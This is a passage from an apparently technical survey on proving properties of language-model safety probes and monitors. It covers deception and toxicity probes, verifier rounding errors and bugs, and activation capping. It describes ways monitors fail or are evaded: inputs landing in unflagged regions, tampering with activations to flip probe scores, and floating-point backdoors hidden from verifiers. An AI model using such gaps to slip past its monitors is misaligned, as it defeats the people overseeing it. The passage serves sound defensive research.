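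Single directions did poorly. On Gemma-3-1B, the better of the two single-direction methods averaged 1.04 out of 2, while the best flat subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) averaged 1.59. The successful subspaces were centred on the concept's average activation rather than on the origin, and most of their advantage came from this centring. A round cloud of points around the average, with no preferred directions, scored 1.39 on this model, although it did much worse on the others.

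These results favour convex shapes, since flat subspaces and round clouds are both convex. They also suggest that the third direction proposed for the weekday ring may often exist, because a concept centred far from the origin has a component that other activations may lack.

The only curved shape in the comparison was a smooth loop through the seven weekdays. On Gemma-3-27B the loop scored 1.93 and the best flat subspace scored 1.84, but on Llama-3.1-8B the best flat subspace scored higher, 1.81 to 1.71. The judge checked only whether the text mentioned weekdays, so these scores don't measure whether points between two days have any meaning in the model.

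Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe the whole activation space as a collection of Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre and directions of variation. A concept can then occupy several clouds. Cutting off each cloud at a chosen density gives a verifier a union of ellipsoids to check, which may be non-convex even though each ellipsoid is convex.

In Appapogu and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 0.32 for weekdays on Llama-3.1-8B, while the flat subspaces scored at least 1.75. The researchers sampled only the cloud most closely associated with each concept. This may explain the low score, because one cloud would produce too little variety if the weekdays were divided among several. A flagged region drawn around a single cloud could likewise miss part of a concept.

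### Evidence for flat boundaries

Linear probes often work well for concepts closer to safety monitoring. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that subtracting the average activations of two groups of prompts gives a nearly optimal direction for detecting harmful intent, even in models whose activations are arranged quite differently. That direction is also nearly perpendicular to the main directions along which harmless prompts vary, so changing a harmless prompt's topic or style should not change its score much.

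A good direction does not determine where the concept's boundary lies. A second method in the paper, based on angles, produced a direction about 73 degrees from the first. Two half-spaces whose directions differ by that much can classify every example in a dataset the same way. But if their boundaries pass through a common point, they classify about 41% of the directions leading away from it differently. A certificate for one half-space would therefore provide little assurance about the other.

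There is evidence both for and against deception forming a convex region. In *Rift* (2026), a linear probe trained on lies in English perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes also transferred between lies told in role-play and lies told in a bluffing game, though less well. A test of whether differences in answer length could explain the transfer between model families gave mixed results. Overall, these experiments suggest that different kinds of lie share a direction.

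*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found more variety among kinds of deception. It compared 2,000 probes using AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is probably too high because it came from choosing the best probes after seeing the results. Tests on synthetic data suggest that some of the gain is real when the kind of deception is known in advance.

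The two papers are compatible if all kinds of deception share one direction and each kind also has its own. A union of half-spaces would suit this case, and the verifier would need only one maximization per kind. But nobody can add a half-space for a kind of deception they haven't thought of.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) make the broadest case for convexity in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. They tested models of images, text, speech, human movement and blood cells. For each class, they took pairs of activations that the model assigned to it, marked ten evenly spaced points on the segment between them, and ran the rest of the network from each point. The score was the share of points that the model still assigned to the same class. A second measure followed paths through neighbouring examples instead of straight segments. They found approximate convexity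 in every domain with both measures, and it usually increased when they trained the whole model on the classes.

At the last layer, the region for each class, like the region for each output token, is a polytope and therefore convex, so it always gets a perfect score on the straight-segment measure. That score doesn't show whether the region is in the right place. The results for earlier layers are more informative, but they are still averages. If 95% of the points between harmful activations remain in the harmful class, an attacker could look for prompts whose activations fall in the other 5%.

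In the 2023 version of the work, the correlation between a class's convexity and the model's later success at recognising it was about 0.23, so convexity explains only about 5% of the variation. Some accounts overstate this relationship. *Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us* (Jensen, 2025), which describes the journal version, reports that the more convex a model's regions are, the better it will learn a specialist task.

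The structure of attention is another reason to expect some convexity, but it does not make the reachable set convex. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of an image model, points out that each output of an attention head is a weighted average of value vectors, so it lies in the smallest convex set containing them. These vectors change with the input, so the outputs from many inputs can together form a set of almost any shape.

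*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) suggests that safety concepts have a richer structure than half-spaces can describe. It bases this partly on findings that categories, such as kinds of animal, are arranged as simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles. Simplices are convex, however, so these findings are a reason to use more half-spaces rather than to abandon convex regions.

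Probe accuracy alone can't show whether a concept forms a convex region. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, stresses that a linear probe reads only a few directions, so a concept can take any shape in the others without affecting the probe's accuracy. In one robot model, activations traced an L as the distance to an object changed. One direction tracked distances from 15 to 70 centimetres, and a nearly perpendicular one tracked shorter distances. A probe trained only on the longer range would have missed the arm of the L that tracked shorter distances.

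### Boxes around toxic text

In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues tried to prove that toxicity classifiers flag every point in a region of harmful activations. They fine-tuned three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to give the probability that a conversation is toxic. Each classifier ends with a linear probe and a sigmoid. They collected the final activations for 10,000 toxic examples and drew the region around them.

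This reverses the question of whether inputs can drive activations into a flagged region. A successful proof would show that a region of harmful activations lies entirely within the classifier's half-space. It would cover only the final layer, so it would not show which prompts produce activations in the region.

Their first kind of region was a box along rotated axes. If entry i ranges from l_i to u_i, the lowest score in the box, before the sigmoid, is

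Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

where w and b also use the rotated axes. This takes one pass through the entries, and the answer is exact for the box. They also grouped the examples into clusters and drew a smaller box around each one.

Their second kind of region was a mixture of Gaussians. A linear probe turns each Gaussian into a normal distribution of scores with mean w · μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. Coverage is the share of the mixture that scores above the threshold.

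| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic test examples caught | Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic examples | Box proof | Gaussian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 0.070 | failed | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 0.002 | failed | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 0.003 | failed | 80% |

No configuration of one or more boxes passed. Lowering the threshold until the classifier caught all 100 toxic test examples did not help either.

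### What the low recall means

Kezins and colleagues tested the boxes by building them from 9,900 examples of toxic text and counting how many of 100 new examples they contained. GPT-2's single box contained 83. Llama's contained only 23, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28. They conclude that harmful content in Llama occupies a vast region that is hard to enclose in any convex shape.

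The number of dimensions could explain most of this without any unusual geometry. Along one fixed axis, the chance that a new example falls outside the range of 9,900 similar ones is 2 in 9,901. Llama's activations have 4,096 axes, and a new example misses the box if it falls outside the range on even one of them. If the axes were independent, the box would contain about 44% of new examples on average, and with the worst kind of dependence it could contain as few as 17%. For GPT-2's 768 axes, these figures are 86% and 84%, close to the measured 83%.

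Fitting the axes to the same 9,900 examples should lower recall further, because it makes the box fit those examples more closely than new ones. A recall of 23% is therefore about what we might expect even if Llama's toxic activations formed a single convex cloud. Harmless activations in the middle of the toxic ones would be better evidence of non-convexity. Llama showed little sign of this, since its box had a precision of 89%. GPT-2's box had a precision of only 56%, but GPT-2 was also the weakest of the three classifiers at separating toxic from harmless text.

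### What the failed proofs add to testing

The single-box proofs were bound to fail because each box contained all 10,000 toxic examples, at least one of which scored below the threshold. Kezins and colleagues cite the low-scoring examples as confirmation that the failures reflect real misses. They are right, but computing the 10,000 scores had already found those misses and was enough to show that the proofs would fail.

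A linear score over the smallest convex set containing some examples is lowest at one of the examples. If every example had scored above the threshold, that alone would have proved that the classifier flags everything in the convex set. The proof would not have covered the other points in a box around the examples, which are mostly towards its corners.

Those corners are so extreme that the box proof would probably have failed anyway. The furthest of 10,000 normally distributed values is typically almost 4 standard deviations from the mean, and the worst corner of the box is about that extreme on every axis at once. If all 4,096 axes contributed equally and independently to Llama's score, that corner would be nearly 250 standard deviations below the average score. Real contributions are unequal, which reduces the figure, but no useful classifier sets its threshold anywhere near that far below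 the average.

The Gaussian coverage avoids the corners, but it is an estimate rather than a guarantee. For BERT, the researchers used a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. A standard fit gives the projected scores the same mean and variance as the 10,000 measured scores, so the 55% is a normal-curve estimate of a share they could have counted directly. At the same threshold, the classifier caught 86 of the 100 toxic test examples, so either the two sets differ considerably or the normal curve fits badly.

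At BERT's lower threshold of 0.13, Kezins and colleagues report 100% coverage. This figure must be rounded, because a Gaussian has some probability on both sides of any threshold. One of the toxic examples used to build the region scored 0.070, so the classifier would still miss it.

Llama's 80% has a different weakness. Estimating a full covariance matrix for 4,096 entries takes far more examples than they had, so they ignored correlations between entries. If entries that push the score in the same direction tend to rise together, this understates the spread of the scores, and the coverage could be too high. Correlations that cancel out would have the opposite effect. Here too, counting how many of the 10,000 examples score above 0.80 would avoid the problem.

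We could in principle learn more from the results for several boxes, because clustering can leave out some examples, including the low-scoring ones. If a box failed even though all the examples in it passed, that would suggest a problem with an untested combination of entries. But the paper gives only one result for each set of boxes, so we can't tell whether this happened.

A more informative experiment would exclude the examples that already fail, then look for real text whose activation falls in the part of a box below the threshold. Kezins and colleagues say that turning such a point back into a prompt is fundamentally impossible. That is true of a corner that no prompt can reach, but it may be too pessimistic for points that real prompts produce. The SipIt algorithm has recovered prompts from ordinary activations, although it uses the activation at every position and these classifiers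 use only one.

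## What a valid certificate does and does not guarantee

Suppose a verifier has proved that no listed rewording of a customer's question can drive a model's activations into the region that a probe marks as deception. Even if the proof is correct, the company must make six further assumptions to conclude that the model will not deceive customers who ask this question.

| Assumption | How it can fail while the proof stays correct |
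|---|---|
| Same weights | the company retrains or compresses the model after the proof |
| Same arithmetic | the proof uses real numbers, but the deployed model rounds |
| Covered inputs | a customer uses an unlisted word, or the company edits its own instructions to the model |
| Covered layer and positions | the proof covers the end of the question, but the deception begins halfway through the reply |
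| The probe matches the concept | the probe responds to something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples |
| The behaviour needs the concept | the model misleads the customer without producing the activations that the probe looks for |

Engineers can enforce some of these assumptions by recording a checksum of the weights and rejecting any input outside X. Accounting for rounding requires extra mathematics, and only experiments can show what a probe responds to and whether the behaviour depends on it.

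The assumption about weights is easy to break by accident. Companies often compress a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed model computes a different function. The certificate applies to the compressed model only if someone also proves that compression changes the probe's score by less than the certified margin on every input in X. Differential verification methods bound differences of this kind, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that they assume both networks compute with real numbers.

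A chat model adds a new position for every token it writes, so a proof about the last token of the question covers only the model's state just before it starts to answer. To cover the reply as well, X would have to include the question followed by every partial reply the model might write.

### Rounding

A certificate that is valid in real arithmetic may not hold when the model runs on a computer that rounds. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart. Suppose a probe fires when its score exceeds 8.081, and the score is the sum 8 + 0.04 + 0.04. In real arithmetic the score is 8.08, so the certificate is valid with a margin of 0.001. A computer that adds from left to right and rounds after each addition gets 8.0625 and then 8.125, so the probe fires. If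 it adds the two small numbers first, the total rounds to 8.0625 and the probe does not fire.

Many chips keep running sums in a more precise format, which prevents this error. But a model running in bfloat16 usually still rounds the residual stream each time a layer adds to it. Proofs often have small margins because branch and bound stops splitting a case as soon as its bound falls below the threshold. The company could set the verifier to prove a larger margin, but it would need to know how large a margin rounding requires.

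Rounding can produce false certificates. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened an image until a complete verifier could only just certify it. They then took the nearby image that came closest to changing the network's answer and made tiny random changes to it until rounding error changed the answer. They had to search separately for each implementation of the network because the implementations produced different rounding errors. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks that exploited rounding in the verifier's solver to hide a backdoor from it.

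Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs in real-number arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed network. They hid switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One switch computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. With 32-bit numbers the result is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, and with 64-bit numbers it is 1. Depending on the result, the network either works normally, with 98.11% accuracy, or changes its answers, which reduces accuracy to 0.11%. They tested eight verifiers, including several based on CROWN, in ten set-ups, and all ten missed this backdoor.

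Other switches respond to the order in which the computer adds a list of numbers, which can depend on how many inputs it processes together. With one such network, processing ten images together instead of one on a graphics processor raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. All the verifiers detected that backdoor but missed a harder version, which none of the tested computing environments happened to trigger. A chat service that groups users' requests into batches of changing size could compute slightly different activations for the same prompt. Szász and colleagues conclude that bound propagation can be sound for a deployed network if it follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as that network. The deployment must then always compute in that order.

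These networks are sabotaged, so a company that trained its own model might reasonably ask whether rounding matters for it. Murray compared ordinary and sabotaged networks using a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. The certifier computes in exact fractions and certifies images with a Lipschitz bound, the limit on a network's sensitivity described earlier.

On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. A search at the normal radii, 0.141 to 0.3, found none among the test images. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but at such large values, rounding to 32 bits loses the small differences that decide the answer. Accuracy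 fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued, were false.

Language models may resemble the altered networks more than the ordinary ones. The largest activation entry in the ordinary language model that Newhouse and colleagues trained was 148,480, and adjacent bfloat16 values of that size are 1,024 apart.

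Murray bounds the rounding error over the whole input set and subtracts it from the margin. With 32-bit numbers, this reduces the certified share only slightly for most of the classifiers. The share falls from 95.7% to 95.5% for digit images, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for colour photographs. With 16-bit numbers, the method certifies nothing. Its error bounds depend on the product nu, where n is the number of inputs to a layer and u is the largest relative error of one rounding, and the program rejects any layer where nu reaches 1. For a layer with 4,096 inputs computed entirely in bfloat16, nu is 16. Keeping the sums in 32 bits would help a great deal, but the method also does not cover attention or any activation function that a computer has to round, such as GELU.

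Another approach is to check the code that runs the network, using tools made for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight such tools on 912 queries. In their basic set-ups, ESBMC answered 162 queries, all correctly, while CBMC answered 371 correctly and 121 incorrectly. The leading neural network verifiers handle much larger networks, but Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA among those that assume real-number arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

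The verification competition has faced the same problem. It used to accept counterexamples that broke a query's conditions by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim and another refute it, with both counted as correct. In 2026 the organisers began requiring the input to meet the conditions exactly, and they run the network in one fixed software environment. If the network's output meets the conditions only to within 10⁻⁴, they accept the counterexample but do not penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline answers still depend on how a particular program computes the network.

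### Bugs and checkable proofs

A verifier can also issue a false certificate because of a programming mistake. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of queries with hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks for which they could work out the right answers in advance. They found that a popular verifier certified false claims because it mishandled output conditions joined by "or". Its developers have since fixed the bug. Such conditions arise with several probes when the flagged region is the one where any of them may fire.

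Some tools also report success without a proof. SobolBox, which entered the 2026 competition, samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it can return "unsat", the same result other tools return when they have a proof. In its own description, these results are "high-confidence but unsound".

One way to guard against bugs in the verifier is to have it output a proof that a separate, far simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* argues that it is usually impractical to prove a fast, complex verifier correct but realistic to prove a small checker correct. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), researchers have already built one proven-correct checker for neural network proofs.

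The two-ReLU network from the section on computing bounds shows what such a proof contains. When both ReLUs pass their inputs through, the score is 2x₁. The flagged region requires 2x₁ > 2.5, but the input set requires x₁ ≤ 1, so 2x₁ can be at most 2. To prove this contradiction, the verifier only has to record the multipliers 2 and 1, called a Farkas certificate, and the checker confirms that the weighted inequalities add up to the impossible statement 0 < −0.5. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the numbers as exact fractions, so the checker makes no rounding errors and nobody has to trust the solver that found them. The checker must also confirm that the recorded cases cover every possibility.

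The main drawback of a certificate is its size, because every case the verifier splits off needs its own entry and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, add that verifiers have to switch off some of their speed-ups while recording a proof. They propose merging similar neurons to make a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. One proof would then cover the smaller network, and another would show that its possible outputs include all of the original's. They had not yet tested whether this saves space. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead removes recorded steps that the final proof does not need.

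Machine-checked certificates are not yet ready for language models. Marabou's built-in proof system handles piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, but not softmax or GELU. *TorchLean* (2026) brings neural networks into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but its support for the full α,β-CROWN method is unfinished. It also explicitly separates what it proves from how a real machine computes, because a result proved for real numbers can still be false for the deployed model, as Murray's counterexamples to a formally verified certifier show.

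### From the probe to the concept

A valid certificate gives the same guarantee as running the probe on every input in X and finding that it flags none of them. It can't make the probe any better at detecting deception.

For example, suppose 1% of a model's replies to some kind of question are deceptive and the probe catches 81% of these, the recall that Khatri and colleagues measured for harmful text on two datasets. If the probe rarely raises false alarms, a reply it doesn't flag has about a 0.2% chance of being deceptive, down from 1%. A certificate establishes that the probe won't flag replies even to questions nobody has asked yet, but the 0.2% chance of deception remains. The risk would be higher if an attacker looked for cases the probe misses, such as the two thirds of a circular concept that a single half-space left out.

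High accuracy does not prove that a probe has learned its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 concepts, such as *horse*, on an image classifier's activations, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each concept. They then collected images without horses that the horse probe had flagged, and trained a new probe to detect those. The training images for probes made this way included no examples of their concept, yet these probes classified 74% of test images correctly on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

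The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for *sink* and *toilet*, which often appear together. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from things that tend to accompany the concept. If a horse probe mostly responds to fields and fences, a certificate that it never fires would do little to rule out a horse in a stable. These probes were trained on an image network with few examples, so the problem may be less severe for a language-model probe trained on thousands. A model may also represent a concept in a form that the probe does not detect.

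A probe may detect its concept correctly, yet that concept may be the wrong one for the task. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes that recognise harmful *requests* can also predict harmful *responses*, using four families of open chat models and five scenarios. The clearest comparison comes from a scenario that presents each request either as part of a test or as ordinary use. They compared the probes with safety classifiers, which they call judges, and measured both by AUC.

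| Target | Probe | Highest score from three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Is the model's response harmful? | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The probe was nearly perfect at recognising harmful requests but much worse at predicting what the model would do with them. Its lead in recognising harmful requests also shrank from 0.08 to 0.018 when the researchers compared it with the best single judge, which they picked after seeing the results.

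The difference arises because a model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, refused a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe trained on requests scored the prompt at 0.998, and one trained on responses scored it at 0.069. Both scores were correct, since the request was harmful and the response was not. A certificate for the request probe would show that the model represents the inputs in X as harmless. This helps avoid false alarms, but the model might still respond harmfully to a request it represents as harmless.

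Training the probe to predict whether the response will be harmful works much better. In a follow-up study, a probe that read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted harmful responses with an AUC of 0.983 on Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 on the other three models. On Llama it reached 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it was doing more than recognising harmful requests. The follow-up also fixed two flaws in the original data, where item numbers gave away some of the labels and the same requests appeared in both training and testing. The labels still came from other AI models rather than people, so the probe may have learned some of those models' mistakes.

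The same study also shows how easily a probe can look better than it is. In a scenario where the model adopts different personas, response length alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.995 on Llama, so a probe could score very well there by anticipating a long answer. When Li and colleagues changed the activations directly, small changes reversed the probes' rankings in all ten set-ups they attacked, and AUC fell to 0.002 or less. A certificate about prompts can still be valid, because there may be no prompt that produces those activations, but it doesn't protect against someone who can tamper with the activations themselves.

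### From the concept to the behaviour

The last assumption is that the model cannot do the harmful thing without activating the concept. This is sometimes false. For example, a model can give a patient the wrong dose of a drug by mistake, with no harmful intention for a probe to detect.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked at whether the same internal steps drive the probe's score and the model's next token when the model does represent the concept. They replaced the model's MLPs with a close approximation built from sparse features, then traced which features raised the probe's score and which raised the score of that token. Some features appeared in only one of the two traces. The table shows the effect of removing each group of features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model.

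| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing the features that only the probe used cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing any next token. So a low score does not by itself stop the model from writing the same text. For truthfulness, the probe and the next token were less separate, and the features they shared mattered more for both.

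This result has several limitations. Part of the separation comes from how Palit and colleagues chose the groups, since a feature found only in the token's trace had little traced effect on the probe. Their example of a toxic prompt quotes abuse from a harassment report, and the model continues with the word "removed". There is little reason to expect recognition of the abuse to determine that word. They also measured only the next token, whereas deception usually takes a whole reply, and they tested only two models, with at most about two billion parameters. In the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe's own features left the truthfulness score almost unchanged.

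Researchers could test the assumption for deception by removing the concept from a model's activations and checking whether the model stops deceiving people across many full replies. If it did, the assumption would be more plausible but still unproven.

### What a narrow guarantee is worth

A certificate rests on many assumptions, but some useful claims need fewer of them. Suppose the company proves the reverse claim, that its monitor flags every listed rewording of a request for ransomware. Because people already know that these requests are harmful, it doesn't matter whether the probe responds to harmful intent or to technical vocabulary, or whether the model would have refused. The company still needs the right weights, arithmetic, inputs and positions, and someone has to act on the flag. Given those, the certificate rules out evasion by any of the listed rewordings, including those no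 tester has tried. This seems to me the strongest use for such a certificate.

A failed proof can also be informative. If the verifier has split X into cases, the unproved cases show which word substitutions to test first. Troxell and colleagues suggest measurements that can help determine whether a weak model or a loose bound caused the failure. One is the smallest margin found by sampling, and another is how far the interval bound falls below it. On 16 queries from an older benchmark, that gap was at least 200,000 times the sampled margin, which points to loose bounds. A very small sampled margin would instead suggest that the model comes close to breaking the claim. Other measurements include the share of neurons whose behaviour the bounds leave unsettled and the number of input entries that affect the margin.

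Researchers disagree more broadly about how much proofs can do for AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems with three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can audit. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions rather than to the world. Dickson argues that the most serious threats involve people, biology and societies, which nobody can model or measure accurately enough to support a strong guarantee.

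A probe certificate avoids much of this objection because it needs no model of the world. The network is already a mathematical object and its developer knows every weight, so the only physical question is whether the computer carries out the calculation correctly. But the certificate avoids the objection by proving less, since it covers the network's activations and not harm in the world. The evidence connecting the two comes from experiments with probes and behaviour, and Dickson's doubts apply in full to that connection.

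If the six assumptions were independent and someone were 95% sure of each, the chance that all six hold would be about 74%. Perfecting the proof would not raise that figure. But the approach Dalrymple and colleagues propose would need a trustworthy model of how a chatbot's words affect its users, which nobody has. Until someone builds one, a proof about a monitor is a more realistic goal than a proof that the model is safe, provided the company describes it as a proof about the monitor.

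### A checklist for reading a certificate

1. **What is the exact claim?** Find the input set, the flagged region and the threshold, and check whether the claim is that the probe never fires or that it always does.
2. **Is every step a proof?** Look for error terms that someone estimated by sampling, as Zhang and colleagues did beyond GPT-2's first layer, and for tools that answer "unsat" after an unsuccessful search.
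3. **Has a separate program checked the proof?** If not, find out whether the verifier has passed tests with hidden counterexamples, especially for conditions joined by "or".
4. **Which weights does it cover?** Ask for a checksum, and ask whether the company has since compressed or retrained the model or the probe.
5. **How large is the margin compared with the rounding error?** The answer should name the number format and say whether the order of additions can change, for example with the batch size.
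6. **How many real prompts does the input set contain?** A ball around one prompt's embeddings may contain only that prompt.
7. **Can anyone send something outside the input set?** Include longer prompts, earlier conversation, the company's own instructions and direct tampering with activations.
8. **Which layer and positions does the probe read?** Check whether the proof stops at the end of the prompt or continues through the reply.
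9. **What does the probe respond to?** Ask how it performs when the usual accompaniments of the concept are missing, and how many known examples of the concept fall outside the flagged region.
10. **Does the conclusion concern the monitor or the model's behaviour?** If it concerns behaviour, ask for evidence from judged responses and from experiments that remove the concept.

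## Weaker claims to make when the proof fails

A verifier will usually return "undecided" when checking whether any prompt can trigger a probe on a large language model. The company can then alter the model so that no prompt can trigger the probe, accept a bound on how often prompts do, or make a claim about the model's text instead of its activations.

### Forcing activations out of the region

A linear probe fires when its score s(h) = w · h + b exceeds τ. The company can add a step right after the probed layer that replaces h with

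h′ = h − max(0, s(h) − τ) w / ‖w‖².

If the score is at most τ, this clamp does nothing. Otherwise it moves h by the shortest route to the edge of the flagged region. The proof takes one line, because subtracting a multiple c of w / ‖w‖² lowers the score by exactly c:

s(h′) = s(h) − max(0, s(h) − τ) = min(s(h), τ) ≤ τ.

This proof doesn't depend on the prompt, so the result holds for prompts of any length and even for arbitrary embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem that unrestricted embeddings can reach every activation no longer applies, because the added clamp can't produce every output. Rounding could still push a score slightly above τ, so the company should clamp slightly below τ.

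Clamping several probes takes more care, because lowering one score can raise another. Suppose the probes are w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), both with b = 0 and a threshold of 0. The activation (0, 1) scores 0 on the first and 0.8 on the second. Clamping the second moves the activation to (0.48, 0.36), which scores 0.48 on the first and triggers it. The safe method is to find the nearest point at which no probe fires, which requires solving a small optimization problem at every token.

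The guarantee is easy to get because it covers so little. Suppose earlier layers wrote the concept along two perpendicular directions, and the probe reads only one. The clamp limits that one, but an MLP in the next layer can read the other and write the concept back. If the company clamps only the last token, attention can also bring the concept in from earlier positions. The company should record the probe's score before clamping, because a probe that reads the clamped activation can never fire and is useless as a monitor.

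### Activation capping

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a clamp of this kind to keep chat models in character. They had three open models play up to 275 roles, such as a jester or a ghost, and subtracted the average role-playing activation from the average when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction v points towards the model's usual assistant persona. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum score along v instead of a maximum. If v has length 1, it replaces h with

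h − min(0, v · h − τ) v.

They capped activations at 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. On jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four benchmarks. They chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

About 40% of the harmful responses therefore remained, even though capping guaranteed the minimum at every capped layer and token. Lu and colleagues also had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, as we would expect if later layers rebuild what a single clamp removes. Capping may also have unnoticed side effects, because they set the minimum close to the assistant's average score, which means that capping changes activations during many ordinary replies.

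The threshold does not carry over to other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the measurements on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The model's average activation when it answered as itself was above the English minimum only in English. In the other 30 languages it was below that minimum, and the gap was generally larger for languages with less text online, so capping would alter the model's normal activations in all 30. They didn't run the capped model in these languages, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

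The direction itself changes less consistently. Its cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili, compared with 0.97 between two separate English measurements. The English direction was still useful. When Yoo and colleagues pushed activations towards the assistant by a set amount, with no threshold, the model's rate of harmful assistance across nine languages fell from 51% to 23%. Strong pushes along the English direction worked about as well as pushes along each language's own. This suggests that the threshold is the bigger problem, because a cap's inequality still holds in Swahili but its threshold was chosen to suit English activations.

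### Bounding how often the claim fails

The company could instead leave the model alone and run it on n prompts drawn independently from its traffic. Suppose the probe never fires. If its true chance of firing were p, the chance of n clean results would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 20 is about 3. The company can then state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 3/n, meaning that this procedure gives too low a limit at most one time in 20. For 100,000 clean prompts the limit is 0.003%. A single violation would raise it to about 4.7/n. Unlike Hubinger's formula for the risk after clean tests, this one makes no assumption about which rates were likely beforehand.

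If the company sets its threshold τ after scoring the n prompts, and uses their highest score, the same limit applies to the chance that a new prompt scores above τ. But if it retrains the probe on those prompts, it needs a fresh sample of prompts.

A small rate can still mean many failures. At 0.003%, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would have 30,000 violations daily. The limit also covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution, and an attacker can choose others. The earlier request with 40 replaceable words has about 10²⁸ versions. If 100,000 random versions all pass, as many as 3 × 10²³ could still fail, and an attacker needs only one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a 2026 survey, notes that for control systems, too, a bound on the violation rate need not account for the worst case.

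An unfinished proof can give a firmer limit than sampling. If branch and bound has proved that 99% of the inputs being checked are safe, at most 1% can trigger the probe, with no statistical uncertainty. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for networks whose inputs follow a known probability distribution. The method looks for sets of inputs that are all safe or all unsafe, which gives a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. Applying it to a language model would still require bounding the activations over whole sets of inputs, which is the step that fails in deep transformers.

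### Mapping what prompts can reach

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extend the sampling argument from one event to the whole range of a model's outputs. They divide a measured property of the output, such as its length or formality, into N bins. Then they sample prompts and record which bins turn up. A bin with probability at least p escapes m samples with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. Adding this over all the bins, the chance of missing any such bin is at most δ if

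m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

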